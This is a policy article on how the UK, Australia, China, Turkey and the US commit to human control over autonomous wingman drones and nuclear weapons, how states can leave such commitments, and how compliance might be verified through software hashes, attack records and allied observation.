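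Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes Washington's decision to a preference for writing rules with its allies and avoiding explicit international obligations, and China's mainly to doubts about vague principles such as "responsible use". The explanation for China fits its delegate's objection in Geneva that the word "responsible" was a subjective judgement. The claim about American motives is more speculative, though consistent with Washington's long opposition to binding rules.

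### What other wingman states promise

The British government has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Its 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The policy allows a person to exercise control by setting a system's operating parameters beforehand, so it does not necessarily require a human in the loop. American drones that fire within "pilot-defined parameters", as General White described them, could therefore satisfy it.

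Australia, which owns the MQ-28 programme with Boeing, has relied on what it calls a system of control. Its 2019 paper for the Geneva talks described layers that include legal review, design, training and rules of engagement. If one layer fails, the others may still prevent an unlawful attack. However, none of the layers has to be a person's approval of the target, which is a weakness for anyone seeking a firm promise. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Australia has a treaty duty to review the weapon.

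China has supported only a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. In 2018 it backed a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It later defined "unacceptable" weapons as those that combine several features, including the absence of human control throughout their operation and no way to stop them. Almost any practical military drone has an off switch, so a drone that chooses its own targets could still be acceptable under this definition. In 2026 Chinese delegates called human control a core element but objected to text about limiting the duration and area of attacks. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous, since it supports a binding treaty only "when conditions have matured".

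Before the September report was adopted, Turkey, which builds the Kizilelma, put on record that the text creates no new duties and does not require constant human control. It added that a drone may perform autonomous functions, including self-protection, within limits that a person authorised earlier. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it opposes using the experts' work as the basis for a binding treaty. Its statement shows how a government can accept the words "control and human judgment" while reserving the right to build a weapon that shoots back by itself.

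### Nuclear weapons and the B-21

States have made clearer promises about nuclear weapons than about conventional ones. The nuclear promises matter here because the B-21 will carry both kinds of weapon and might one day fly without a crew.

The US defence act for fiscal 2025 contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon had promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to such decisions. The United States, Britain and France jointly made a similar commitment that year. The first version of the Political Declaration on military AI also contained a nuclear commitment, but the November 2023 revision omitted it.

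A statement of policy in a statute is harder to remove than a Pentagon document, because repealing it takes another act of Congress. But it is weaker than a prohibition, because it doesn't withhold money from a system that breaches the principle or penalize anyone who builds one.

The commitment also doesn't clearly require a crew aboard the B-21. A nuclear cruise missile has no one on board, and the human action comes before launch. Officials could argue that an uncrewed bomber was no different if the President ordered the attack and a person launched the aircraft. But a bomber may fly for many hours before it releases a weapon, and governments value bombers partly because they can call them back. If an enemy jammed the link to an uncrewed B-21, it might be impossible to recall. A stronger commitment would state whether a person must act again at the moment of release.

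On 16 November 2024, in Lima, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such understanding between the two countries. It covers only the decision itself, so AI could still help detect an attack or recommend a response. It isn't a treaty, doesn't provide for inspections and doesn't include Russia.

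It is unclear whether American and Chinese officials reaffirmed the understanding in their 2026 talks on AI. The understanding has no expiry date, but it rested on the word of two leaders, one of whom has left office.

### Leaving a commitment and checking it

The commitments differ a good deal in whom they bind and how easily a government can abandon them.

| Commitment | Whom it binds | How a state can leave | What outsiders could check |
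|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Its parties, including Australia, the UK and China, but not the US or Turkey | Written notice, effective after a year, or after the war ends if it is fighting then | The results of attacks, and any records investigators obtain |
| Customary law of armed conflict | All states | No procedure for withdrawal | The same |
| The September 2026 text and General Assembly resolutions | Nobody, legally | Nothing to leave | Votes and public statements |
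| A future protocol on autonomous weapons | Only states that accept it | Probably a year's notice, as for the existing protocols | Whatever its authors agree |
| Political Declaration and REAIM documents | Endorsing states, politically | An announcement, or simply ignoring them | Published policies and training |
| National policies | That country's own forces | A new policy | What parliament, auditors and journalists can obtain |
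| US nuclear statement in statute | The US government | A new act of Congress | Congress, often in secret |
| Biden–Xi understanding | The two governments, politically | Either leader can drop it | Almost nothing |

States leave even binding treaties when they feel threatened enough. Several European countries have recently left the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia. Withdrawal is public and takes time, so other states get a warning. But they might not know if a government changed a setting on its wingman drones.

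Arms control has usually dealt with things inspectors can see, such as missile silos they can count or landmines they can watch a state destroy. A wingman drone's consent settings aren't visible from the outside, and even if an inspector saw the right setting, a technician could load different software the next day.

A state could give inspectors a cryptographic hash of its approved software, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the program. After a disputed attack, inspectors could compare that hash with one taken from the program on the drone. They would learn whether the software had changed without reading it, but they would have to trust the equipment that produced the second hash, and the state would have to let them near the aircraft. A hash of the program alone would also miss a change in the mission file that sets where and for how long consent applies.

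States could instead preserve detailed records of each attack. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to be traceable for similar reasons. Such records would be very useful to a court or a military inquiry, but less convincing to a rival government, because the state under suspicion would produce them. Governments also guard their software closely, and Turkey's statement in September rejected any reading of the text that would require states to share source code.

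Outsiders could also watch how the drones behave. If several drones kept attacking new targets after jamming cut their links, that would suggest autonomous operation. But a pilot might have approved those targets beforehand. Investigators face the same difficulty with Russia's V2U.

A ban on arming any uncrewed aircraft would be much easier to verify, because a missile under a drone's wing is visible. But it would also outlaw remotely piloted drones whose operators approve every shot, and military powers that rely on these drones would not accept it.

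Allies can check each other's promises more easily than rivals can. Partners who fly together can see each other's control screens, share records from exercises and compare their rules for giving approval. The Dutch government, a partner in the American programme, could make human approval of each target a condition of flying its drones alongside American ones. Dutch pilots would notice if the Americans stopped seeking that approval.
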